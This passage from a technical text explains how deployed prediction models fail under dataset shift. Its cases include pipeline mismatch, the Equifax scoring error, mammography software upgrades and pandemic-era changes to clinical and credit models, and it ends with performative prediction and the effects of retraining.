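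A monitor could hardly have missed this change, because every count under an old code fell to zero. But testing before release could have missed it. Researchers often mix all the years together and split the patients at random, partly because the public version of this database hides the dates. The random forest with raw codes had an AUROC of 0.82 with this kind of split. When Nestor and colleagues tested it on future years, its AUROC averaged 0.76 and varied widely from year to year.

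### The same patients through two pipelines

The data pipeline can also differ from the one used in training as soon as a model is deployed. Developers usually train on a research database, where staff have had time to complete and correct the records, while the deployed model reads whatever has arrived so far. This is called training-serving mismatch.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the effect of such a change at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their model predicted which patients would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. Data took between a day and a week to reach the research database, so they built a live pipeline with a delay of less than eight hours. They ran the model on it for a year without showing clinicians the scores. Afterwards, they extracted the same patients' data from the research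 database and ran the model again.

The model's AUROC was 0.778 on research data from the year before, 0.767 on live data and 0.783 on research data for the same patients as the live data. The total loss therefore splits into two parts:

total loss = 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011

change over time = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005

change of pipeline = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

The model did slightly better on the second year's patients, but the live pipeline reduced performance by more than that gain. These differences are small. The 95% confidence interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, and the loss from the pipeline was not statistically significant. The Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where lower is better) instead worsened mostly between the two years of research data, from 0.163 to 0.186, and rose only to 0.189 with the live pipeline.

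The two pipelines often gave the model different inputs for the same patient on the same day. Of 8,070 features, 77% differed at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient days. Some differences came from ordinary record-keeping, such as a body mass index that staff updated during the stay. To find which differences mattered, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live features at a time with the research version. In data from the first half of the study, replacing the features for patients' past medications raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, far more than replacing any other group did.

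Some training data would be unavailable to a live system. Subasri and colleagues filled gaps in their records with the patient's previous result and filled any remaining gaps with the next one. This method can fill a gap on Tuesday with Thursday's result, which a live system making a prediction on Tuesday would not have yet.

Whether a batch test detects the mismatch depends on its reference group. If the operator compares live data with the training data, the test may raise an alarm on the first day, and staff may mistake the mismatch for a change in the patients. If the reference group is the first month of live data, the mismatch is in both groups and the test cannot detect it. Comparing the same patients' data from both pipelines reveals the mismatch in either case, but the operator has to wait for the research data to arrive.

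### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

In credit scoring, one company's pipeline error can affect many lenders at once. Equifax (2022), one of the main US credit reporting companies, acknowledged a coding error that affected how it calculated some credit scores between March 17 and April 6, 2022. It found that the scores of fewer than 300,000 consumers had shifted by 25 points or more, even though the information in their credit reports had not changed.

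The error occurred in a step between the credit reports and the scores. Equifax acknowledged in a statement, published in Inman's *Equifax coding issue possibly skews thousands of mortgage credit scores* (2022), that it might have miscalculated "certain attributes used in model calculations". The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later investigated, and its case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, attributes the inaccurate scores to "test code" that Equifax had introduced into the live environment of a scoring server. Equifax agreed to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) without admitting or denying the order's findings. It also agreed to pay a $15 million penalty that covered failures in handling consumers' disputes as well.

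Lenders had little chance of spotting the error themselves, because a wrong score has the same format and range as a right one, and a score of 640 is not unusual. Equifax told Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, that the error might have affected about 12% of the scores based on Equifax data in that period. Fannie Mae (2022) announced this to lenders on June 1, eight weeks after Equifax fixed the error.

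A batch test would have helped only some lenders. Suppose credit scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and the error moves 12% of them by 25 points (the standard deviation and the uniform size of the error are invented). If all the affected scores fall, the average drops by three points, and a one-sided test needs about 6,900 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If half rise and half fall, the average stays the same and the standard deviation grows by less than 0.4%, which takes about 220,000 applications to detect. Equifax could detect the error much more easily, because it could recalculate each consumer's score and compare it with the one it had sent.

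Equifax says that most scores did not shift and that a shifted score did not necessarily lead to a worse credit decision. Both points are reasonable, but an applicant just above a lender's cutoff could be denied a loan after a drop of far less than 25 points.

### When a hosted model changes behind the same interface

Many applications send text to a language model that another company hosts and receive an answer in a fixed format. If the host replaces the model but keeps its name and the format, the application keeps running. Users send the same questions and the right answers are the same, so this is not strictly a distribution shift, and an OOD detector or batch test on the users' text cannot detect it. The replacement does shift the input distribution of any other component that uses the model's answers.

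Monitoring the answers helps if their overall distribution changes. Suppose a moderation system accepts the hosted model's decision when its reported confidence exceeds 0.9 and sends the other posts to a human reviewer. If the new model reports high confidence more often, reviewers receive fewer posts, and counting those posts would show the change.

The number of flagged posts can also stay the same while the decisions change. Suppose the old and new models each flag 400 of the same 10,000 posts, but only 300 posts are on both lists. Both models flag 4% of posts, but 200 posts now receive a different decision. To find them, the operator has to compare the two models' decisions on the same posts, so it needs either the old model's saved decisions or access to the old model. The comparison does not show which model is right about those 200 posts.

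Embedding services can fail in a more obvious way. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Many search systems find relevant documents by comparing a question's embedding with stored document embeddings. Suppose each embedding has two numbers. A document about refunds is stored as (1, 0), one about deliveries is stored as (0, 1), and a customer's question about a refund becomes (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.8 to the refund document and 0.6 to the delivery document, so the system returns the refund document.

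Suppose a new embedding model rotates every embedding by 90 degrees. The same question becomes (−0.6, 0.8). Its similarity to the stored refund document falls to −0.6, while its similarity to the delivery document rises to 0.8, so the system gives the customer the wrong document. The new model is just as good as the old one, and the search would work again if the operator recalculated the stored embeddings with it. A schema check passes because the embedding has the right length and contains ordinary numbers. A batch test on the question embeddings would probably detect the change quickly, but a test on the questions' text would not.

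Some hosts let customers choose between a general model name, which refers to the current version, and a dated version that is meant to stay the same. Using a dated version prevents most silent replacements until the host retires it. The host may still change other software that affects the answers, such as a content filter.

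## When the measuring equipment changes

The pipeline errors described so far happen after the measurement, but new equipment changes the measurement itself. An acquisition shift is a difference in the devices or settings that produce a model's inputs. It can change the model's scores even when a person looking at the images notices nothing unusual.

Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where services take mammograms (breast X-rays) of large numbers of healthy women and recall those with suspicious images for further tests.

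### From X-ray to model input

A mammography machine compresses the breast under a plastic paddle and sends X-rays through it to a detector. The X-ray dose, the shape of the paddle and a grid that blocks scattered X-rays all affect the raw image. The manufacturer's software then reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts the contrast to suit the human eye. AI products usually analyze this processed image because hospitals rarely keep the raw one for long (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026, *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*).

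Suppose five neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 10, 10, 14, 10 and 10. The bright one could be a speck of calcium, which is sometimes a sign of cancer. New software sharpens the image by adding to each pixel half the difference between that pixel and the average of its two neighbours. The speck rises to 16 and the pixels beside it fall to 9, so the contrast between them grows from 4 to 7. A radiologist sees a slightly crisper speck, but a network that has learned to respond to bright specks may produce a higher score, even for harmless specks in healthy breasts.

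Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 machines across the UK. The machines covered seven models, and each model ran two to seven versions of its workstation software. Only about a third of the Siemens machines used the standard dose, and the rest used between 80% and 150% of it. Across a separate set of 26 Hologic machines followed from 2011 to 2024, two to six software versions were in use at any one time. The researchers read these settings from test image files and did not measure their effect on any AI product.

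Each image file's header records the software version and processing settings, but the settings are often unexplained strings of letters and numbers. Manufacturers' notes do not always list everything an upgrade changes, and a hospital sometimes cannot reverse an upgrade that turns out badly.

Training data often predate the machines a model will be used with, because developers have to wait for a later screening visit to confirm that an image was normal. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 examinations, 46% of which came from a single software configuration of one older model of Hologic machine.

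Radiologists' performance is not a reliable guide to whether a change of settings affects a model. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared radiologists with an ensemble of leading models from a public competition on 28,278 mammograms. When X-ray exposure was one standard deviation higher, the ensemble's specificity (the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared) was 4.5% lower, while the radiologists' did not change significantly. Greater compression of the breast was associated with lower specificity for the radiologists but not for the ensemble. These are associations in past records, so although they were adjusted for several clinical factors, they do not prove that the settings caused the errors.

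### Why the ranking survives and the decisions fail

Suppose a model's scores for women without cancer follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of these women score above the recall threshold. The threshold is then 1.645 above their mean score. If an equipment upgrade raises every score by 0.5, the threshold is 1.145 above the new mean, and 12.6% of women without cancer score above it. AUROC does not change, because the scores keep the same order.

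To see the effect on cancers, suppose that 80 of 10,000 women have cancer and that their scores average 2.5 higher, with the same spread. These are the rounded results:

| | Scores unchanged | All scores up by 0.5 | All scores down by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer recalled | 500 | 1,250 | 160 |
| Cancers recalled (of 80) | 64 | 73 | 51 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

After the upward move, the model finds nine more cancers but also causes about 750 unnecessary recalls, which staff would soon notice. The downward move is more dangerous because the model misses 13 more cancers while recalls fall by two thirds, which could look like an improvement.

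AUROC is also a poor guide if only some machines change. If half the women attend a clinic whose upgraded machine raises scores by 0.5, the AUROC for all the women together falls only from 0.961 to 0.957.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

A commercial AI product had a similar problem in an evaluation published in 2023, which used 55,916 past examinations from the breast screening programme in Grampian, a region of Scotland. The product's AUROC was 0.95, but at the threshold the vendor had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

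The vendor then calculated a threshold for this programme, which exposed a second problem. On four of the five mammography machines, the AI's monthly recall rate suddenly rose about threefold, from 8–13% to 24–39%. The rises came at different times, and each coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software. The AI product had stayed the same, and the radiologists who read the images first showed no comparable rise.

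Because the machines were upgraded on different dates, a change in the women attending is unlikely to have been responsible. It would have had to coincide with the software change at each machine. The remedy was to use a higher threshold for images taken after the upgrade than for those taken before it. On examinations not used for calibration, the AI then recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and flagged 261.

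Mackenzie and colleagues describe the upgrade as a change in sharpness "hardly visible to the human eye" and say recalls rose about fourfold. They identify it as Hologic's version 1.10.0.412, which also raised the dose for thinner breasts and added optional new processing of the breast's edge. The evaluation, however, recorded a move from version 1.7 to 1.8, so it is unclear which change in the images shifted the scores.

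### Google's trial in the NHS

In a later study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem as it happened. They ran a Google model at 12 National Health Service (NHS) screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. The model read 9,266 cases, and its output did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had used data from around 2016 to set a separate threshold for each of the two services that ran the sites.

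Most outcomes were not yet available, so they monitored the recall rate. They wanted it to be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. After about two weeks it was far higher, and they raised the thresholds:

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
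| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought the first service to the target but left the second more than five points above its first reader. AUROC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98 in the trial, the same as in the older data from these services, so anyone monitoring only AUROC would have seen no problem.

The trial found 73 cancers, too few to monitor how many the model was missing. Recall rates are available much sooner, but they count useful and unnecessary recalls alike, and they varied considerably from week to week.

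Newer machines are one likely cause of the rise. In the older data, from 115,973 women at five services, the model recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those X-rayed on the older Hologic Lorad Selenia. Hologic made both machines, so a check that recorded only the brand would have missed the difference. But each service had its own threshold, and if the newer machines were concentrated at certain services, some of the gap could come from those thresholds or from differences in the women who attended.

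If the scores are roughly normal, the gap between 6.3% and 10.9% corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. By the batch-test formula given earlier, an operator who knows the old mean could detect this shift with about 70 women, provided that the test covers only the affected machine. But for a single score, the total variation distance is only 0.12, so a detector that uses only the score can flag images from the new machine at most 12 percentage points more often than images from the old one. A detector that uses the whole image could do better if the change is clearer elsewhere in the image.

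### Separating the machine from the patients

Kelly and colleagues list several causes, all present in their trial. The machines had changed, the human readers had become more cautious about recalling women without cancer, and the mix of cases was different. Their study was not designed to measure each cause separately, but their figures make some explanations less plausible than others.

Cancers made up 0.79% of the cases in the trial. Even if that share had doubled since 2016, the extra cancers would have added less than half a percentage point to the recall rate. A larger share of women attending for the first time would not explain the rise either. In the older data, the model recalled 7.1% of first-time attenders and 6.5% of women overall, so even if every woman had been a first-time attender, the rate would have been well below 11%. A change in how strict the human readers were would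 affect the gap between their recall rate and the AI's, but not the AI's own rate. Changes in the images are therefore the most likely main cause, though differences between the women that these figures do not capture may also have contributed.

A Swiss study adjusted for some of those differences. In Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a commercial AI product scored 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine on a scale up to 100. The researchers first chose the single threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity, which was 23. They then chose a separate threshold for each machine in the same way. The missed cancers in this table are ones that the screening programme's radiologists had found:

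| | Siemens Inspiration | GE Pristina | Philips L50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Women flagged, shared threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers missed, shared threshold | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Cancers missed, own threshold | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

The Philips scores remained about ten points lower on average after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history, previous surgery and whether the woman was attending for the first time. The women X-rayed on the Philips machines were not healthier either, since radiologists found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations on those machines, compared with 5.3 on the Siemens machines and 3.9 on the GE machines. The low scores therefore probably come from the images.

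This is a real example of the downward move in the invented table. With the shared threshold, the AI flagged few of the women examined on Philips machines and missed more than a third of the cancers that radiologists had found in that group. Using a separate threshold for each machine reduced the total number of women flagged by nearly a third, but the AI still missed 8 of the 33 cancers in the Philips group. Blum and colleagues consider the AI's performance on the Philips machines poor even with a separate threshold, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using the AI on some devices.

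A new threshold can correct a shift that moves all scores together, but it cannot recover information that the model fails to extract from a new kind of image. Kelly and colleagues similarly expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate drift, while large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining. The Swiss numbers are small, though, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so the separate thresholds look somewhat better than they would on new mammograms.

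An executive at the company that sells the product said its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect it had too few Philips images to learn from, but could not check because the company has not published the details. The product was licensed for all three machines, and the screening programme did not know about the difference in scores beforehand.

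The difference was present from the first day, so a batch test against the programme's first month would have missed it, but comparing the machines with each other would have revealed it.

The best way to separate the effects of a machine change from differences between patients is to compare images of the same subject. X-raying women on two machines would expose them to extra radiation, but a laboratory can X-ray the same test object before and after an upgrade. Mackenzie and colleagues show two such images from one Fujifilm machine, taken five months apart with nearly identical exposures. The later image has visibly higher contrast, which they attribute to new processing settings. Because a test object is not very like a breast, the images show that the processing changed but not how much an AI's scores would change. A hospital that keeps raw images can process them with both versions of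 the software and compare the model's scores for the same women before it releases the upgrade.

### How detectors respond to a change of scanner

Kelly and colleagues, Blum and colleagues, and the Scottish evaluation do not report running an OOD detector. These studies show that a change of equipment can do harm, but not that a detector would have missed the change. Evidence about detectors comes from other kinds of medical image.

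The benchmark collection *OpenMIBOOD* includes a test on microscope images of tumour tissue. A classifier learned to distinguish dividing cells from lookalikes and from other tissue, and the detectors had to flag images that differed from the training data mainly in the slide scanner used. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.53 and the energy score 0.54, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.59 and ViM 0.60. Of the 24 methods tested, 23 scored no higher than 0.60.

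The exception, MDSEns, scored 0.99. It also uses Mahalanobis distance, but it combines distances from many layers of the network, while the other version uses only the features just before the final layer. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which a new scanner is likely to alter, while later layers keep mainly what the classifier needs. MDSEns did much worse on images of a different kind of cell from the same scanner and institution, so it seems strongest at recognising changes in image style.

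MDSEns also had an advantage that an operator may not have, because it weights each layer using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A hospital could do this if it already had images from its next scanner, but not if it didn't know an upgrade was coming. The researchers warn that the method's results may be misleading.

Results on brain scans in the same collection varied much more. On a test set that included scans from a withheld scanner, ViM and a method based on the nearest training examples both reached 0.99, but the maximum softmax probability scored only 0.37 and the energy score 0.34. That set also contained a different type of MRI scan, which looks obviously different, so we cannot tell from these figures how well any method detected the change of scanner alone.

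A network's training task also matters. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) compared detectors on networks trained on fetal ultrasound images for four different tasks. When different scanners changed the image quality, almost every detection method worked significantly better on networks trained to identify the scanner than on those trained for the other three tasks. A network trained only to diagnose is less likely to keep information about the scanner. An operator could therefore train a separate network to detect equipment changes, but would then have to run two models.

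These experiments measured detection but did not show how much each scanner change harmed the predictions. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both, using CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. Their models predicted survival and three forms of treatment failure, such as the cancer spreading to distant organs. For each outcome, they trained models on scans made with one range of settings and tested them on scans made with another. They varied pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current, which gave 16 comparisons.

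They measured accuracy with the C-index, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to whichever of two patients dies or has their cancer return first. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The C-index fell in all 16 comparisons, by amounts from 0.001 to 0.30. The largest fall, from 0.89 to 0.59, was in predicting distant spread when the exposure time changed.

Nine standard detectors mostly failed to detect the scans with new settings. Their AUROCs, averaged over the four settings, ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, depending on the method and outcome. In the comparison where accuracy fell most, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.36, so it usually scored the changed scans as more familiar than the ordinary ones.

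Zhao and colleagues attribute this reversal to how a survival model uses its logits. A large logit in a classifier is evidence for a class, but the logits in their models describe risk over successive periods. Familiar scans tended to have strongly negative logits, while the changed scans had logits closer to zero. Higher logits give a lower energy, which the detector treats as a sign of familiarity, so it rated the changed scans as more familiar. Part of the failure therefore comes from using classification detectors on a different kind of model, and the figures may understate how well these detectors work on an ordinary diagnostic classifier.

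The researchers also tried HazardDev, a detector made for survival models. It adds up the differences between a patient's predicted risk in each period and the average in the training data. It did a little better, with average AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.59. But it keeps the sign of each difference, so it gives its highest scores to patients with high predicted risk. It would therefore also flag patients who really are sicker, even if they had been scanned on familiar equipment.

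Changes that reduced accuracy more were not reliably easier to detect. For HazardDev, the rank correlation between accuracy loss and ease of detection was 0.05 across the 16 comparisons. Both quantities are uncertain because each test group had just 100 patients. About 12% of patients in the dataset had distant spread, so the fall from 0.89 to 0.59 probably depends on about a dozen of them in each group. The scans date from 2005 to 2017. If hospitals changed their scanner settings during those years, they may have changed their treatments too, and some of the lost accuracy could come from the changes in treatment instead.

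## When rules and behaviour change, including in response to the model

New treatments, rules and habits can make a model wrong even if its operator never replaces any hardware or software. They may change which people the model scores, what an entry in their records means, or what happens to them afterwards. Input monitors, which here include OOD detectors and batch tests on the inputs, detect some of these changes much better than others.

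### When hospitals postponed planned operations

In spring 2020, many hospitals postponed planned operations to make room for COVID-19 patients. People having planned operations are often fairly healthy, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. The hospitals belonged to four health systems. The researchers lined up the data by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day:

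| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% but the number of alerts rose by 43%. Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share of patients with alerts to cancelled operations and more severe illness among the patients who remained.

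The weekly figures suggest that both mattered. In the first week after the first case, the hospitals had about 1,200 fewer patients but almost as many alerts as before, as one would expect if most of the missing patients were at low risk. But cancelled operations cannot explain why alerts rose by nearly a third between the second and third weeks, when the number of patients hardly changed. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the alert rate only from 9% to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), which is less than half of the actual rise to 21%.

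The study counted alerts but did not measure their accuracy. Sicker patients should trigger more alerts, so some of the extra ones were probably correct.

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. Wong and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that letter, say more cautiously that a shift could have caused the extra alerts, but that even accurate alerts can disrupt a short-staffed hospital.

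The model had also been weak before the pandemic. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a validation study there found an AUROC of 0.63, and only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis. With 43% more alerts, nurses would have had many more false alarms even if the model had not become less accurate.

A change this large is easy to detect. A batch test on the share of patients with an alert needs only about 50 patients to detect a rise from 9% to 21%. Tests on the inputs can work too. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) trained 269 models to predict who would die in hospital after an operation, using data from patients who had surgery at a university hospital in Munich from 2014 to 2019. In April and May 2020, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests found significant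 differences in many inputs, including the patients' ages, which had not differed significantly in the first three months of the year.

The models got worse. Their average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends heavily on how many flagged patients actually die, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. These figures are uncertain because only 22 patients died in the two pandemic months. The death rate stayed at about 1%, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the decline in performance.

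Detecting such a change is not enough to decide how to respond, because the rule behind it may be temporary. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, followed the same hospital until October 2021. The AUROC of a model trained before the pandemic fell from 0.95 on earlier patients to 0.91 in the first wave, then recovered to 0.94 by the second without retraining. Versions also trained on first-wave patients did worse in the following months, and the researchers warn against retraining too early.

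The warning is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. First-wave patients made up only 2% of the new training data. The neural network that lost the most accuracy after retraining may simply have been a poor fit, since it also did worse on held-out patients from its own training period (0.88, compared with 0.94 for the original).

People can also change who appears in the data without any rule requiring it. In April 2020, visits to emergency departments in the UK's National Health Service were 57% lower than a year earlier. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital in Southampton will admit. In March, fewer people were walking in and fewer came with wounds, weeks before the model's performance measurably fell. Its AUROC then dropped from 0.856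 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. Average precision rose over the same period, but only because a larger share of the patients needed admission.

### When an entry in the record changes its meaning

A rule can also change what people's records mean while the same people stay in the data. The CFPB told lenders in 2020 that the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law Congress passed that year, required them to report borrowers who had sought relief because of the pandemic as current (up to date with their payments). According to Hunton's *CARES Act Imposes New Rules for Credit Reporting Under FCRA*, borrowers who were already behind kept their delinquent status until they caught up, and the rule applied to relief granted since January 31, 2020.

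"Current" had meant that a borrower was making payments, but it now also covered borrowers who did not have to make them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 900 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers are current and 3% of them will default, while the other 100 are late and 30% of them will default, for a total of 57 defaults. Now suppose that relief lets the second group skip payments before any of them falls behind, and that this delays their defaults without preventing any. The bank then records all 1,000 borrowers as current, and 5.7% of them will default. A model trained on the old records still predicts 3%, or 30 defaults.

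An OOD detector would not flag these borrowers, because having no late payments is the most common case. A batch test would quickly detect that late payments had fallen from 10% to zero. But staff who didn't know about the new rule could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the borrowers' finances.

Student loans had the longest gap between what credit records showed and whether borrowers were paying. Payments restarted in 2023, but missed payments did not appear on credit reports until early 2025. By then, nearly 10 million borrowers were behind on $250 billion of debt, according to Axios' *Record-breaking share of student loans marked delinquent, report says* (2025), which cites the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Researchers at the bank had found that the pause in payments improved borrowers' credit scores. The bank's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments*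 (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) estimated that the scores of more than nine million borrowers would drop significantly once reporting resumed.

*Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (Haughwout, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded delinquency rate for student loans jumped from below 1% to nearly 8% as the pause in reporting ended. Some credit scores fell by more than 100 points, according to Fox Business' *Student loan delinquencies surge, sending credit scores plunging for borrowers*. A year later, just over 10% of student loan balances were past due, close to the level before the pandemic, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026).

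Many of these borrowers had stopped paying before 2025, so much of the jump came from the change in reporting. A batch test comparing each quarter with the previous one would have raised an alarm in early 2025, just as the records were becoming informative again, but not during most of the period when they were misleading. A test against 2019 data would have detected the unusually low delinquency rate during the pause, but by 2026 its readings would have been nearly back to normal. A model trained on records from the pause could still be wrong at that point, because it would have learned from "current" borrowers who were not paying.

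These publications describe credit records and scores, and none of them tested a lender's model. They show that the meaning of the records changed, but not how many lending decisions were wrong as a result.

Payment rules have changed medical records in a similar way. Finlayson et al.'s *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes one case. After US public health insurers introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and reported mortality among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals had probably begun to record sepsis in patients with milder illness.

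A count of diagnosis codes would reveal such a jump immediately. If the patients had not changed, their temperatures and blood results would stay the same, so comparing these with the code counts would suggest that the change was in the paperwork. Finlayson and colleagues recommend defining a condition from clinical measurements instead of billing codes, which makes a model less sensitive to payment rules. If a model uses the code as its training label, the new payment rule changes the right answer as well as the input.

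The supplement also cites a study of when doctors order laboratory tests. For up to 86% of the tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a prediction model than the result did. Doctors often order a test because they are worried, so the order itself is a sign of risk. If a hospital adds the test to a standard bundle for every new patient, the order no longer carries that information, but the model still raises the patient's risk score. An input monitor would detect the increase in testing, but not that an order had become a weaker sign of illness.

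### When a prediction changes the outcome

Most predictions are meant to lead to action, and the action can change whether the prediction comes true. This is called performative prediction, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, according to *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones. A bank that predicts a default and therefore charges a higher interest rate may make the default more likely. A sepsis alert is meant to prompt treatment that prevents the harm it predicts.

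Some evidence suggests that alerts change outcomes. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports lower mortality after an emergency department introduced such a model. Nurses passed about 55% of the alerts to doctors, and those patients were more likely to receive antibiotics in time. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another alert system, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not address it. Clinicians may have responded faster to some kinds of patient than to others, so the alerts may not explain all of the difference.

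Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have a serious complication without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the complications, so the records show only 20. The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who have the complication, then appears to be 20%, although it would have been 40% if staff had not acted on the alerts.

The inputs do not reveal this, because the patients are the same as before. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases like this, where performativity "surfaces only in the label Y".

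The outcomes alone do not reveal it either. The observed precision depends on two unknown quantities:

observed precision = risk without treatment × (1 − share of complications prevented)

A precision of 20% is consistent with a 40% risk without treatment and a treatment that prevents half of the complications. It is also consistent with a 20% risk and a useless treatment, in which case the model now greatly overestimates the risk. Data from more patients would reduce the uncertainty in the 20% figure but would not help show which explanation is correct.

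Comparing flagged patients with the others does not solve the problem, because the model flagged them for being different. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) show in *Actions Have Consequences* that such a comparison mixes the effect of the prediction with the differences between patients, and that assigning predictions at random would separate the two. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that the operator first has to define the monitoring target in causal terms. In the example, the target could be the risk patients would have faced without the alert.

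Self-fulfilling predictions make a model look better than it is. In Gower-Winter and Krempl's palliative care example, a prediction of death may lead doctors to stop trying to cure a patient. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would die even with curative treatment, and another 10 die because they no longer receive it. Those 10 avoidable deaths count as correct predictions, so the model's precision rises from 40% to 50%.

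### What the next model learns

Retraining can turn a misleading measurement into harm. Suppose the hospital treats patients only if their predicted risk is at least 30%. The 100 patients above have a predicted risk of 40%, so they receive treatment, and 20 of them have complications. A model retrained on these records predicts a 20% risk for such patients, which is below the threshold. The next year, 100 patients just like them go untreated, and 40 have complications. Another round of retraining restores the prediction of 40%, and the cycle starts again.

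The predictions can also settle at a bad level. Suppose staff adjust the intensity of treatment to the predicted risk θ, and the resulting rate of complications is 0.4 − 0.5θ. A prediction of 40% then leads to a rate of 20%. If the hospital retrains the model each year on the previous year's outcomes, the predictions go from 40% to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and eventually approach 26.7%. The prediction and the actual rate then agree, so an ordinary check would show no problem. But about 27 of every 100 patients now have complications, compared with 20 in the first year.

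The theory describes this with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model in use. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

Repeated retraining instead chooses the model with the lowest loss on the data produced under the previous model, θ_t:

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t)

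If this process reaches a model that retraining no longer changes, that model is performatively stable. A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk. In the example, with squared error as the loss, the stable prediction of 26.7% has a performative risk of 0.196. The optimal prediction is 32.5%, with a performative risk of 0.189. This prediction is too high, since only about 24% of patients would then have complications, but it leads to more treatment, which makes complications rarer and outcomes easier to predict.

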